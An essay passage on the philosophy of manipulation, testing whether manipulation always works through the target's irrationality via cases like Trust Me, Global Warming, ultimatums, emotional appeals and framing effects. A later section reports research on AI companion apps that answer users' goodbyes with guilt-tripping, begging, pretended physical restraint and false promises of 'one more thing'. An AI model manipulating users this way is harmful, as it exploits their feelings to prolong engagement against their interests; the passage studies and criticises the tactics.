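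Without that flaw, the verdict that James manipulates Jacques is much less convincing. Suppose Jacques sensibly believes that he should give up his motorbike if his eyesight is failing. James wants to buy the bike cheaply, so he shows Jacques good evidence that his eyesight is failing, and Jacques sells. As in the original story, James has an ulterior motive and offers only good evidence, but it is far from obvious that he manipulates Jacques. The original story probably gets some of its force from its horrible ending and from the bad premise that James knew he could use.

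Jacques presumably does not know that James wants him dead, and it is hard to say how much this matters. A promise is less reliable when the person making it would gain by breaking it, but the strength of an argument does not depend on who offers it. Still, if Jacques had known James's motive, he might have looked harder for objections or asked what James had left out.

### Two months of good advice

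Mills says that a manipulator judges reasons by how well they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they work better.

In Trust Me, a man intends to tell you a lie in two months' time, one so egregious that he doubts you will believe it. To win your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, convincing you of various things with sound arguments, making true claims that are easy to check and criticising people who lie. Just before the time is up, he has to leave the country for good, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you throughout, and that you could reasonably say so if you read the man's journal a year later. He also thinks the good choices you made on the man's advice were partly products of manipulation.

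You had plenty of evidence that the man was trustworthy, so you reasoned well. Gorin adds that you did not overlook any hidden reason to distrust him. His plan to lie would normally have been such a reason, but he was not going to be there to tell the lie.

That last step is too quick. Besides believing the man's statements, you presumably believed that he was honest or wished you well, and this was false from the first day. A defender of the fourth version can say that the man gave you a faulty belief about his character, even if the belief was reasonable and did little harm.

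Acting manipulatively is also different from manipulating someone. Suppose a swindler befriends a rich widow but dies before he asks her for money. He acted manipulatively throughout their friendship, and he manipulated her into trusting him. But if he once told her, correctly, that it was going to rain, he did not manipulate her into taking an umbrella. Gorin's verdict is convincing about your trust, which you would have withheld had you known the plan. It is much less convincing about your particular choices, which would have been just as sensible if anyone else had given you the same advice.

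Noggle defines manipulative action by what the influencer is trying to do, so on his view Trust Me need not be a counterexample. The two months of good advice are the first stage of an attempt to plant a false belief, even though the attempt fails for lack of time.

### A candidate with another agenda

In the case called Global Warming, Candidate Green thinks global warming is the most serious problem of the day and runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she will lose if she centres her campaign on this. She does not plan to lie, but with the help of polling experts she adopts the most popular positions on other issues, whether or not she agrees with them. She argues for them persuasively and wins. She then aggressively pursues her emissions policies, which most of her voters oppose.

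Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also objectively the right ones. So people who voted for Green because of her platform did what the reasons supported, and for those reasons. He thinks she manipulated them anyway.

But voters elect a person who will make decisions about everything, including emissions. Even if Green was right about every popular issue, they may not have had most reason to vote for her, because her plans for emissions counted against her by their own standards, perhaps decisively. How much they knew about those plans matters a great deal, and Gorin doesn't say.

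Suppose Green said little about emissions and let people think the popular policies were her priorities. Voters normally assume that a candidate's priorities in office will roughly match the ones she campaigned on, and candidates know this. Green broke that understanding. Her voters had a false belief about what they were getting, and many would not have voted for her without it. This does look like manipulation, and also a lot like deception.

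Now suppose she printed her emissions plan in the manifesto, answered questions about it truthfully and meant to carry out all the popular policies as well. The voters considered the whole platform and voted for it. The only remaining objection is that she chose the rest of her platform because it was popular. Politicians do this constantly, and some people would say that is how democracy works, so it's no longer clear that she manipulated anyone.

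So the same thing that makes Green look manipulative also gives her voters a false belief. Gorin could stipulate that her emissions policies were right too. Then the voters who knew nothing about the policies would have chosen correctly on every count and been wrong only about Green herself. The dispute would then be about whether a mistaken belief about the influencer is a failure of reason.

### Reasonable mistakes

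The widest version of the requirement must count reasonable mistakes as failures of reason, so its defenders can no longer claim that manipulation can be detected by examining how the target thinks. Someone who checked the reasoning of a juror fooled by expertly forged documents, or of the voters who believed Jones, would find nothing wrong with it.

A version of the requirement that covers reasonable mistakes could still be true if every target has at least one false belief about the manipulator. Radim Belohrad defends something close to this. As Cohen (2023) reconstructs his argument in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, all manipulation involves hiding one's true intentions, and hiding them deceives the target by creating a false belief about the influencer's state of mind. Cohen rejects both claims.

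Against the first, he describes people who understand exactly what is being done to them. In one example, a daughter is making a trivial decision that is none of her mother's business. Her mother brings up everything she suffered as a parent and asks how her daughter can treat her this way. The daughter recognises the guilt trip, but it still works. In another example, Dan feels lazy and tells John that a maths problem is too difficult for him but that John will solve it in no time. John knows that he is susceptible to flattery, but he does the problem anyway.

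Belohrad grants that targets sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks the test for manipulation is whether the manipulator could state his intentions openly. Cohen doesn't see why that should be the test if the target already knows those intentions. Cohen also mentions open-label placebos, which help some patients even though their doctors have told them the pills are placebos. That example is weaker than the others, because a doctor who tells patients this doesn't seem to manipulate them in the ordinary sense.

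Belohrad's other reply is that open influence a person can't resist is really coercion. Cohen answers with an example adapted from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a woman who wants her husband to stay at home seduces him, knowing he finds it hard to resist. In Cohen's version, the husband catches on and starts pretending he needs to go out. The wife sees through this but decides that carrying on is still her best option. If open seduction were coercion, the couple would be coercing each other in a game they both play voluntarily.

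Cohen disputes the second step. He argues that keeping quiet about your intentions is deceptive only if the other person is entitled to expect disclosure, for instance because of a promise or a professional duty. In his case Stroke, Isaac has mostly recovered from a stroke but feels worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she remembers that Isaac used to be proud of his carpentry and has a soft spot for her, so she asks him to build one. Everything she tells him is true. Cohen thinks that she manipulates him, kindly, without deceiving him.

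He may be right about the word "deceive", but Stroke doesn't give us a target without a faulty mental state. Isaac thinks that Nicole wants help, when her purpose is to give it, and a false belief is faulty whether or not the person who caused it counts as a deceiver. Only the open cases challenge the widest version of the requirement, and the daughter and John are imperfect examples, because she feels too guilty about a trifle and he lets vanity decide who does the maths.

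### Lies to strangers

Cohen also denies that all deception is manipulation. In one example, a passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but he is in a foul mood and wants to avoid a conversation, so he says "No clue!" Cohen thinks Smith lies without manipulating the passer-by, because Smith doesn't need any insight into the passer-by's mind and the passer-by plays no role in any plan of his.

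Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville take the opposite view. According to Cohen, they regard deception as a kind of manipulation that is purposeful and covert. Krstić has also criticised Cohen's earlier work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In that work, Cohen distinguished deception from manipulation by how they produce the false belief. One of his examples is a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to believe that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen says that the company manipulates them but does not deceive them, because making a pill blue isn't an assertion. By Krstić and Saville's definition, the company presumably does deceive them, so long as it acts covertly and on purpose.

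Whether simple lies count as manipulation affects how easy it is to refute the irrationality requirement. If Krstić and Saville are right that they do, Smith manipulated someone who merely believed a stranger's answer to a simple question, and counterexamples to the structural version are common. If Cohen is right that they don't, critics need a case in which the influencer has more of a scheme, as Jones does.

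In a 2012 essay, Daniel Dennett argued that influencing a decision is not manipulative so long as the person's rationality is involved. Bart Kamphorst and Annemarie Kalis replied that people can manipulate one another by openly exploiting rationality. They argue that many factors weigh implicitly on a rational decision, and that someone who adjusts those factors can change which reasons a person endorses. Dennett responded in the same volume, in *Commentary on Kamphorst and Kalis* (2014). Their argument is good against Dennett's test, which would also clear Jones of manipulation. It is less effective against the irrationality requirement, because a defender can say that these implicit factors are where the person's reason fails.

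### In search of a target who makes no mistake

A counterexample to every version of the irrationality requirement would need a target who knows what the influencer wants, has no false beliefs or disproportionate emotions, and chooses the best option. Cohen offers two candidates.

In one, which he calls Salami, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, and Gabby is indifferent between D and A. Daphne persuades her to choose B. After a while C seems a sensible next step, and Daphne argues for it, and later for D. Gabby never notices the plan, but each choice is reasonable and she had no objection to D from the start. The example's weak point is that Gabby has to get used to each stage before the next one seems natural, and getting used to something isn't a reason to go further. Because the options are only letters, it is also hard to tell how much the arguments influenced her choices.

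The other candidate is more lifelike. A beggar watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but nobody can give every time, and a minute earlier he would have walked past. Now he isn't in a rush, his hand is already in his pocket, and his children are watching. He wants to teach them that the needy come first, and he would be embarrassed to eat the chocolates in front of this man. He gives the money, acting on his own values.

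Arguably, the father let embarrassment decide for him, but he also had a good reason to give to the beggar on this occasion. It is doubtful whether the beggar manipulated him. Fundraisers and teenagers also wait for a good moment to ask, and most people would call that tact or cunning depending on how they felt about the request.

### When giving in is the better choice

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are more promising examples, because nobody doubts that they are often manipulative and the target usually knows what is happening. They work by making it unpleasant to refuse.

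Suppose a friend wants you to spend Saturday helping him move house, and says the friendship is over if you don't. A free Saturday is worth 6 to you and the friendship is worth 10. Before the threat, refusing would have left you with both, for a total of 16. Now refusing leaves you with 6 and giving in leaves you with 10, so you give in. You are 6 worse off than if you could have refused and kept the friendship, but you understood the situation and picked the better of your two remaining options.

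This assumes that he means it. If the probability that he will carry out the threat is p, then refusing is worth 6 + 10(1 − p), which is 16 − 10p, so giving in is better only if p is greater than 0.6. Someone who gives in to an obvious bluff has made a mistake. Giving in may also encourage him to do it again, and if you expect that to leave you worse off by more than 4, you should refuse even a sincere threat. But a friend could easily mean what he says and be unlikely to need help moving again, and in that case you should help him.

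Nagging can work in the same way. A parent who buys a teenager a phone to get some peace may have judged correctly that the peace is worth the money. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that nagging may wear down targets' resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. A parent who gives in at the fortieth request for that reason has failed in the way the requirement predicts. Peer pressure also comes in both forms. A teenager who accepts a cigarette may be exaggerating how much her friends would mind if she refused, or she may be right that they would drop her.

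The encyclopedia also quotes an example that Faden, Beauchamp and King count as manipulation. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because this seems likely to improve their relationship. The patient may be giving the doctor's mood too much weight, but a patient who will depend on that doctor for years may be right to give it that much.

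### Weakness of will

Noggle has a reply, which Cohen sets out and then attacks. An influencer can make it rational for someone to do what they don't want to do by rewarding it so well that it becomes their best option, or by penalizing refusal so heavily that giving in becomes the least bad one. According to Noggle, manipulative pressure does neither. It succeeds only when the target is akratic, or weak-willed, and mistakenly chooses the lesser good by overreacting to an incentive or a threat.

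Some emotional blackmail fits this description. Suppose the friend would only sulk for an evening, which lowers the value of refusing from 16 to 13. Giving in is still worth only 10. If you know this and help him anyway because you can't face the sulking, you have acted against your better judgement, as he was counting on you to do.

In the original story, though, giving in was the better choice, so Noggle has to say that the friend did not manipulate you. He could call the threat coercion, but that sounds wrong, because people are normally free to end a friendship and the encyclopedia lists threatening to withdraw friendship as a manipulative tactic. It would also be odd if the friend manipulated you by threatening to sulk but not by threatening something worse.

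This won't seem odd to a philosopher who thinks coercion is just manipulation with more pressure, because the friend would then move from manipulation to coercion as he raises the stakes. Cohen argues that the amount of pressure doesn't distinguish the two. A gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes is coercing you. A rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for the same shoes is manipulating you, even if you find his offer much harder to refuse than the threat.

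Cohen's main objection to Noggle is that people can respond to pressure sensibly. His example is Barnhill's camping trip story, in which he thinks agreeing to go is rational and even wise. Barnhill's exemption for manipulated situations covers that story, but it would also cover your friend, who has attached a real downside to refusing. If the exemption covers every real downside that an influencer attaches to refusing, it excludes much emotional blackmail, nagging and peer pressure. The irrationality requirement would then hold largely because its defenders had excluded the cases that don't fit it.

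The exemption is harder to apply to another of Cohen's examples. You keep wavering between two options, x and y, only because you find final decisions hard. A friend who knows you well can see that x is better for you by your own standards and that you will end up choosing it. He worries that x may soon be unavailable, so he rushes and prods you until, anxious and irritated, you shout that you'll choose x. Cohen calls this manipulation by pressure and denies that you made a mistake or were weak-willed. Renzo could reasonably object that you did the right thing for the wrong reason, which was to stop the prodding. That objection doesn't work for the friend with the ultimatum, because keeping a friendship is a good reason to give up a Saturday.

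Cohen also thinks a well-adjusted person will sometimes yield to social pressure even when it seems less than rational to do so. Other people often notice things they can't explain on the spot, and it is healthy to doubt one's own judgement a little. If he is right, even an overreaction to pressure is not always a mistake. He and Noggle continued the argument in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, where each commented on the other's paper.

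### The psychiatrist and the malingerer

Rudinow's 1978 paper, one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, includes a malingerer who manipulates a psychiatrist without fooling him. A psychiatrist in that position needn't be irrational. He might be certain that the man is faking and still have no better option than to go along with it, because of the hospital's rules or because the man is ready to make a scene.

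According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow first defined manipulation as influence by deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure because he thought it is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

What Rudinow's definition covers then depends largely on what counts as a weakness. A compulsion clearly does. An influencer can also use a doctor's conscientiousness or a friend's loyalty, but nobody would advise people to get rid of those traits. If they count as weaknesses, the definition can cover both the psychiatrist and the person who gives up a Saturday, without requiring either to be irrational. If a weakness has to be a defect, the definition has trouble covering either case.

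### What is left of the requirement

The Election case refutes the claim that manipulation always bypasses reason. The voters who believed Jones had consistent attitudes, so the case also refutes the structural version. They followed their evidence too, so it refutes any version that requires the target to go against her evidence. Defenders could save these versions only by denying that Jones manipulated anyone, and that denial is hard to believe.

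The widest version, which counts every false belief, unfitting emotion and weak-willed choice as a failure of reason, is more defensible than Gorin thinks. He is right that manipulators can use good reasons as tools, but in both Trust Me and Global Warming the target seems to have a false belief about the influencer. The credible ultimatum is a more serious problem. A defender has to say that a friend who makes one isn't manipulating you, either because he has only changed your situation or because he is coercing you. Neither answer is absurd, but both mean giving up a standard example of manipulation to save the theory.

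The weaker claim that manipulators only aim at a failure of reason accounts for Trust Me but not for the ultimatum. The friend wants you to think carefully about what the friendship is worth, because if you do, you will agree to carry his boxes on Saturday. He doesn't need you to be confused or weak-willed.

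## Emotional appeals and other non-rational influence

A friend who gives you an ultimatum at least gives you a reason to carry his boxes. People also change their minds because of photographs, good clothes and candlelight, which aren't obviously reasons. Anyone who thinks non-rational persuasion always involves irrationality has to explain what mistake each of these people is making.

Some people influenced by non-rational means make a mistake in reasoning. Others don't respond to reasons at all, as when a shopper hums along to a tune, which is neither good reasoning nor bad. And sometimes a person responds to reasons the influencer didn't supply, because people often have a good reason but overlook it until something other than an argument draws their attention to it.

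### Warnings, imagination and good clothes

The smoker frightened by a photograph of a diseased lung is one counterexample. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle borrows a similar one from Blumenthal-Barby about a graphic warning against texting while driving.

Suppose a driver has known for years that texting at the wheel kills people, but does it most days anyway. She watches a film of a crash, feels sick, and from then on keeps her phone in the glovebox. The film isn't an argument, and she already knew its message. But she has become less irrational, because she no longer acts against her own view of the risk.

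She may be reacting to the blood and not to the risk, since an equally bloody film about a trivial danger might have affected her just as much. If so, her response matches the facts only because the film-makers chose a real danger. But much the same is true of a patient who believes a good doctor and would have believed a quack, and we don't usually call that patient irrational.

Noggle also discusses appeals to the Golden Rule. A man who parks across his neighbour's drive knows that it is inconvenient. When you ask him to imagine being blocked in on the morning of a hospital appointment, he winces and moves the car. Noggle finds it hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even those aimed more at feelings than at facts. This one probably helped the man understand how bad being blocked in would be, which he had grasped only vaguely before.

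Imagining oneself in someone else's place can mislead. Someone who loves surprise parties may put himself in a shy colleague's place and organise one the colleague won't enjoy. Someone trying to influence others can also choose whose place they imagine. A defence lawyer who gets jurors to imagine themselves in the defendant's place, but never in the victim's, may win more sympathy for the defendant than the facts warrant.

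Dressing up for an interview is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Noggle points out that one day's clothes are little if any evidence of what someone is like from day to day. So an interviewer who thinks more highly of a candidate's accounting because of his jacket has made a mistake, much like the house-hunters who offered more because of the cookies.

The example works better if we remember that interviewers expect a jacket. If nearly every candidate wears one, it hardly raises anyone's rating, and a candidate in a jacket mainly avoids the lower rating he would get in a tracksuit. The jacket is also some evidence that he knows how people dress in that office and wants the job enough to make the effort. An interviewer who concludes only this is reasoning well. Another interviewer may enjoy the company of a well-dressed person, which is neither rational nor irrational as long as it doesn't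 affect her scores.

### Courtship

Few people fall in love because of an argument. In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss discussed seduction and defended her views on deception and autonomy. In a commentary on the paper, Martin and Strudler agree with her that seduction is sometimes morally fine, but disagree about why deception is wrong when it is. Buss thinks it is a metaphysical error to claim that deception and autonomy essentially conflict, while Martin and Strudler think autonomy helps explain why deception is wrong.

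Martin and Strudler treat seduction as their basic case of deception. But much courtship is open, so a defender of the claim about non-rational influence can't always point to a false belief as the mistake. For example, a man cooks dinner for a woman he likes, lights candles and wears a shirt that suits him. She knows exactly why he has done this, and by the end of the evening she is more attracted to him.

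She would be mistaken if she took the candles as evidence that he was reliable. She would be weak-willed if she had decided, for reasons she still accepted, not to get involved with anyone this year. Without a detail like that, it is hard to say what is wrong with her thinking, because being drawn to someone in a flattering light isn't a conclusion about him.

*The Amorality of Romantic Love* suggests why it is hard to find a standard that she has failed to meet. It argues that reasons for love are not all moral, and that they depend on the lover's own model of love, which reflects her experience, attachment style and social norms. If so, no outsider can list the qualities a man must have before her feelings for him are appropriate. The paper also accuses some philosophers of love of a moralistic fallacy, roughly the mistake of inferring that a feeling doesn't suit its object because it would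 be wrong to have it. For example, it might be wrong of her to fall for her sister's husband, but he could still be as lovable as she feels he is.

Non-rational influence therefore does not always involve irrationality. The driver responds to a reason she already had, and the woman at dinner responds mostly without reasons but is not irrational for doing so.

### Emotions that fit

An emotional appeal can still go wrong, and the usual test is whether the emotion fits the facts in kind, strength and object. Fear is the right kind of emotion for a danger, anger for a wrong, and guilt for one's own wrongdoing. Spilt coffee may call for annoyance but not rage. A diner who is angry with the waiter about the chef's mistake has the right kind of emotion, perhaps in the right strength, but directs it at the wrong person.

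If emotions can fit the facts, feeling them may be a way of registering reasons. Neblo (2020) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who suggests that feelings play a role in morally justifying actions like the one sense perceptions play in justifying factual claims. On this view, a person's indignation helps justify her judgement that something is unjust, just as seeing rain helps justify her belief that it is raining.

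Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, agrees that emotions can belong in good persuasion, but thinks they are more like beliefs than perceptions. Dow starts from Aristotle, who counted arousing an audience's emotions among an orator's "proofs". Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in which she said that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could do as much work as any man.

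In Dow's reconstruction, listeners to Sojourner Truth's speech come to admire what women contribute. This admiration makes them indignant that women are treated so much worse than men, and Truth's jokes about the confusion of the "poor men" lead them to ridicule the opposition. They conclude from the injustice and the absurdity that they should not oppose women's suffrage. The evidence supports the emotions, which act as intermediate conclusions and support the final one. Dow grants that a listener could follow the argument without any emotion, and that reflection alone cannot establish whether real audiences go through these steps.

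Dow uses an example from the philosopher Michael Brady to argue against the comparison with perception. A bull with sharp horns is advancing rapidly towards you, which is good evidence that it is dangerous. If fear were a perception of danger, your fear would be further evidence, just as seeing rain for yourself adds to the evidence you had from a colleague who told you about it. But your fear doesn't seem to add anything to the evidence of the horns and the speed.

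Brady's argument is convincing about the bull because you have already noticed everything that frightens you. It is less convincing about a woman who feels uneasy in a stairwell and can't say why. She may have heard a sound without consciously noticing it, so she would be sensible to treat her unease as a warning. But this exception doesn't cover someone who frightens an audience on purpose, because fear that a film-maker produces with music isn't evidence of danger.

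Dow's view limits what emotional persuasion can properly achieve. When the prophet Jonah warned the people of Nineveh that destruction was coming, their fear justified changing their ways only as far as they had good reason to believe him. More frightening language would not have made his case stronger. Dow also excludes emotions based on something the audience merely imagines, such as pity for Anna Karenina, because people can't support a conclusion with a premise they don't accept. This doesn't rule out appeals to the Golden Rule. The man who blocked the drive only imagined being shut in, but he came away with a belief about his neighbour that he did accept.

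### The same fear at two levels of risk

Suppose a doctor tells a patient there is a 1 in 5 chance that the mole on her back is a dangerous cancer. She says she will have it removed after her holiday. The doctor has seen what can happen to people who wait, so he describes one of them to her in detail, with photographs. She becomes frightened, cancels the holiday and has the mole removed that week.

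Let the harm of leaving a cancer until after the holiday be 1,000, and the harm of cancelling the holiday be 50. With a 1/5 chance of cancer, the expected harm of waiting is 1/5 × 1,000 = 200, so she is right to cancel. Fear is the right emotion because she is in danger, and the mole is the right thing to fear because the danger comes from it. Her fear is also strong enough to make her accept a harm of 50 to avoid an expected harm of 200. Her mistake was her earlier calm, which the doctor corrected.

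Now suppose the doctor shows her the same photographs and makes her just as frightened, but the chance of cancer is only 1 in 1,000. The expected harm of waiting is 1, and she gives up 50 to avoid it. Fear is still the right emotion, and she still fears the right thing, but her fear is much too strong. If the doctor knows this and wants her to be that frightened anyway, he manipulates her by both Noggle's and Barnhill's standards, even if he tells her the true odds.

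These numbers are more precise than the test is. Nobody knows exactly how much fear a 1 in 5 chance warrants, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of something terrible still warrants some. An emotion can also be useful without being fitting. If she could have the mole removed in ten minutes next door, at a cost of 0.5, removal would make sense even at 1 in 1,000. Exaggerated fear might then lead her to the right choice, but Renzo would say that she made it for the wrong reason.

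### The trouble with a wider idea of reason

Some emotions respond to the facts, so one could say that appeals to them are a kind of rational persuasion. Noggle argues that this view avoids the implausible result that every emotional appeal is manipulative, but doesn't tell us which ones are. That is close to the question philosophers hoped to answer by talking about bypassing reason.

A fitting emotion can lead someone astray, which is a difficulty for the view that manipulative appeals are those that produce unfitting emotions. Suppose an undertaker gets a widow talking about her husband before he shows her the coffins, and she buys a mahogany one that she can't afford. Her grief is for the right person and is no stronger than her loss deserves, but it is not a reason to choose mahogany. Dow's account can explain this because it requires an emotion to support the conclusion that the audience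 draws from it. Noggle could say that the undertaker fixed her attention on her loss when she should have been thinking about the price.

### Sharing the emotion

Keith Dowding, whose work includes *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018), sets out ideal conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under these conditions, persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Dowding doesn't define manipulation directly, but Noggle thinks the conditions suggest that manipulators appeal to what they themselves regard as bad reasons or inappropriate emotions.

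The ban on arousing emotions one doesn't share correctly covers a politician who whips up fear of a minority he isn't afraid of. It also covers the undertaker, assuming he feels no grief for the widow's husband. And it can be applied without working out how much fear or grief the situation calls for.

But suppose an emergency officer feels no emotions because of a brain injury. She knows that a coming flood will kill people who stay in their basements. She describes vividly what will happen to them, and the residents become as frightened as they ought to be and leave. Taken literally, Dowding's ban forbids this. She could only read out the predicted water level. That can't be right, because she helped the residents respond to a real danger. The ban would also apply to a cancer specialist who has given the same warning two thousand times and no longer feels much when giving it. Yet it would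 allow a mother to frighten her children with her own excessive terror of thunderstorms.

The obvious fix is to let persuaders appeal to any emotion they sincerely think is fitting. The emergency officer then passes, but the revised test is very close to Noggle's 1996 account and, like that account, doesn't count the sincere racist as manipulative. Dowding's own version makes more sense in the setting he proposed it for. Citizens trying to settle a question together have some claim to know what actually motivates the speaker, whereas people in the path of a flood mostly need to evacuate.

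If chatbots have no emotions, the literal ban would forbid every emotional appeal they make, including an urgent warning to someone with chest pains. A better rule would distinguish between appealing to a user's emotions and claiming to have emotions. A chatbot that feels nothing can still give an alarming warning that is accurate, but it can't truthfully tell a user that it needs her.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

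People use chatbots on companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai for friendship, romance or company. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They collected 200 responses from each of six apps to farewells sent after a conversation of four exchanges. Two of the researchers classified the responses and analysed those they agreed on.

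Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of responses used at least one tactic that the researchers counted as emotional manipulation. The rates were 59 per cent at PolyBuzz, 57 at Talkie, 31 at Replika, 26.5 at Character.ai and 13.5 at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness and produced no such responses, so a companion app doesn't have to behave this way. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The researchers did not establish whether the tactics came from developers' instructions or emerged from training.

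In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Five of the six replies were manipulative and came from the apps.

| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
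| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user to stay and claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the control did. But the control reply closed the conversation, while the others invited an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might also have kept people talking, and the experiment did not test one. Some of the effect may therefore be due to ordinary politeness.

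The researchers asked participants how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie promised to say one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry users wrote brief retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. Participants did report guilt, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), but people can feel guilty about leaving and still leave.

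This evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked. The researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings, and participants rated their feelings only after chatting. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the curiosity explanation. The promise of one more thing raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but barely changed enjoyment. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

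Neither experiment involved people who had been talking to the same companion for months. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* leaves open the possibility that guilt matters more in longer or more intimate relationships. De Freitas has since written a working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (May 2026), which Harvard D3 cites. Someone who feels responsible for caring for a companion may be much more easily swayed by guilt than someone who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier.

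In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Begging and pretended restraint made them more inclined to stop using such an app, but the promise of one more thing did not. In an April 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas adds that people who perceive a manipulative intention are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. This gives some support to Susser and colleagues' idea that people can correct for an influence once they notice it.

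### Guilt, curiosity and a few more messages

A user may stay on a companion app because she feels guilty about leaving. Guilt is warranted only if she is doing something wrong, and logging off at bedtime isn't wrong. Even if the companion had feelings, leaving would be no more wrong than going home from a friend's house at bedtime. If she knows this and stays anyway, her feelings and actions conflict with her own judgement. If she believes that the companion will suffer terribly without her, staying may be consistent with her beliefs, but her belief is probably false. Either way, the app has influenced her through a faulty mental state.

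A user who stays because she is curious is harder to fault. Suppose a companion app says it has one more thing to tell her, and she spends a minute and a half finding out what it is. If she is glad to have heard it, her curiosity was fitting, and it is doubtful that the app manipulated her. If the app had nothing to tell her, it gave her a false belief, but she acted reasonably on it. She would be less reasonable if the same thing had happened every night for a month. She would be weak-willed if she had firmly decided to be asleep by midnight and was still asking questions at two.

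Extra messages are therefore a poor measure of irrationality. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message, and found that 75 per cent of these people said again that they were leaving. Some called the chatbot creepy. About 43 per cent of the total were polite, and one told it to take care of itself. Politeness is an easy habit to carry over from dealing with people, and it took these users only a few seconds, though it may be pointless towards something that can't be hurt.

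A lack of enjoyment is not a reliable sign that a tactic is manipulative, though *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* treats it as one. People enjoy flattery and don't enjoy films about car crashes. A more useful test is whether a reply produces a fitting emotion that bears on the decision to stay. Begging fails this test if the companion doesn't need anyone. The promise of one more thing passes if the companion has something worthwhile to say, but a user who has already said goodbye can find that out only by staying.

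## Framing the same facts in different ways

The doctor who frightened his patient with photographs showed her something new. A doctor can also change a patient's decision by choosing between two true descriptions of the same risk. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. This looks like a clear example of influence that works through irrationality, because the patient's choice seems to depend on a difference in wording that cannot matter.

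Some psychologists think that the way a doctor describes the same facts can convey his opinion. A doctor who mentions how many patients die in an operation, rather than how many survive, may be letting the patient know what he thinks of it, and she may be sensible to take the hint. If so, he can mislead her with his choice of words without exploiting any flaw in her reasoning.

### The disease problem

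The best-known framing experiment is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
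|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72 per cent chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: 28 per cent |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22 per cent chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will: 78 per cent |

The two sure options describe the same programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. The two gambles are also the same. Each student saw only one version, so none gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

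Either choice can be reasonable, since a cautious person may prefer to save 200 people for certain and a bolder one may prefer a chance of saving everyone. But letting the wording decide seems to be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging the heights of two mountains, where your answer shouldn't depend on where you stand. Under the principle psychologists call description invariance, equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. Someone who knew the descriptions were equivalent and still preferred the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other would seem to be structurally irrational.

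Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a formula from a later version of the theory, in which a gain of x is worth x to the power of 0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option has the higher value. If people think of the same outcomes as losses, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of about 195 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths as a loss of about 186, so the gamble is the smaller loss. This calculation leaves out the theory's adjustment of the probabilities. It also leaves out the extra weight the theory gives to losses, but including that wouldn't change either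 comparison.

### A smaller effect, but a real one

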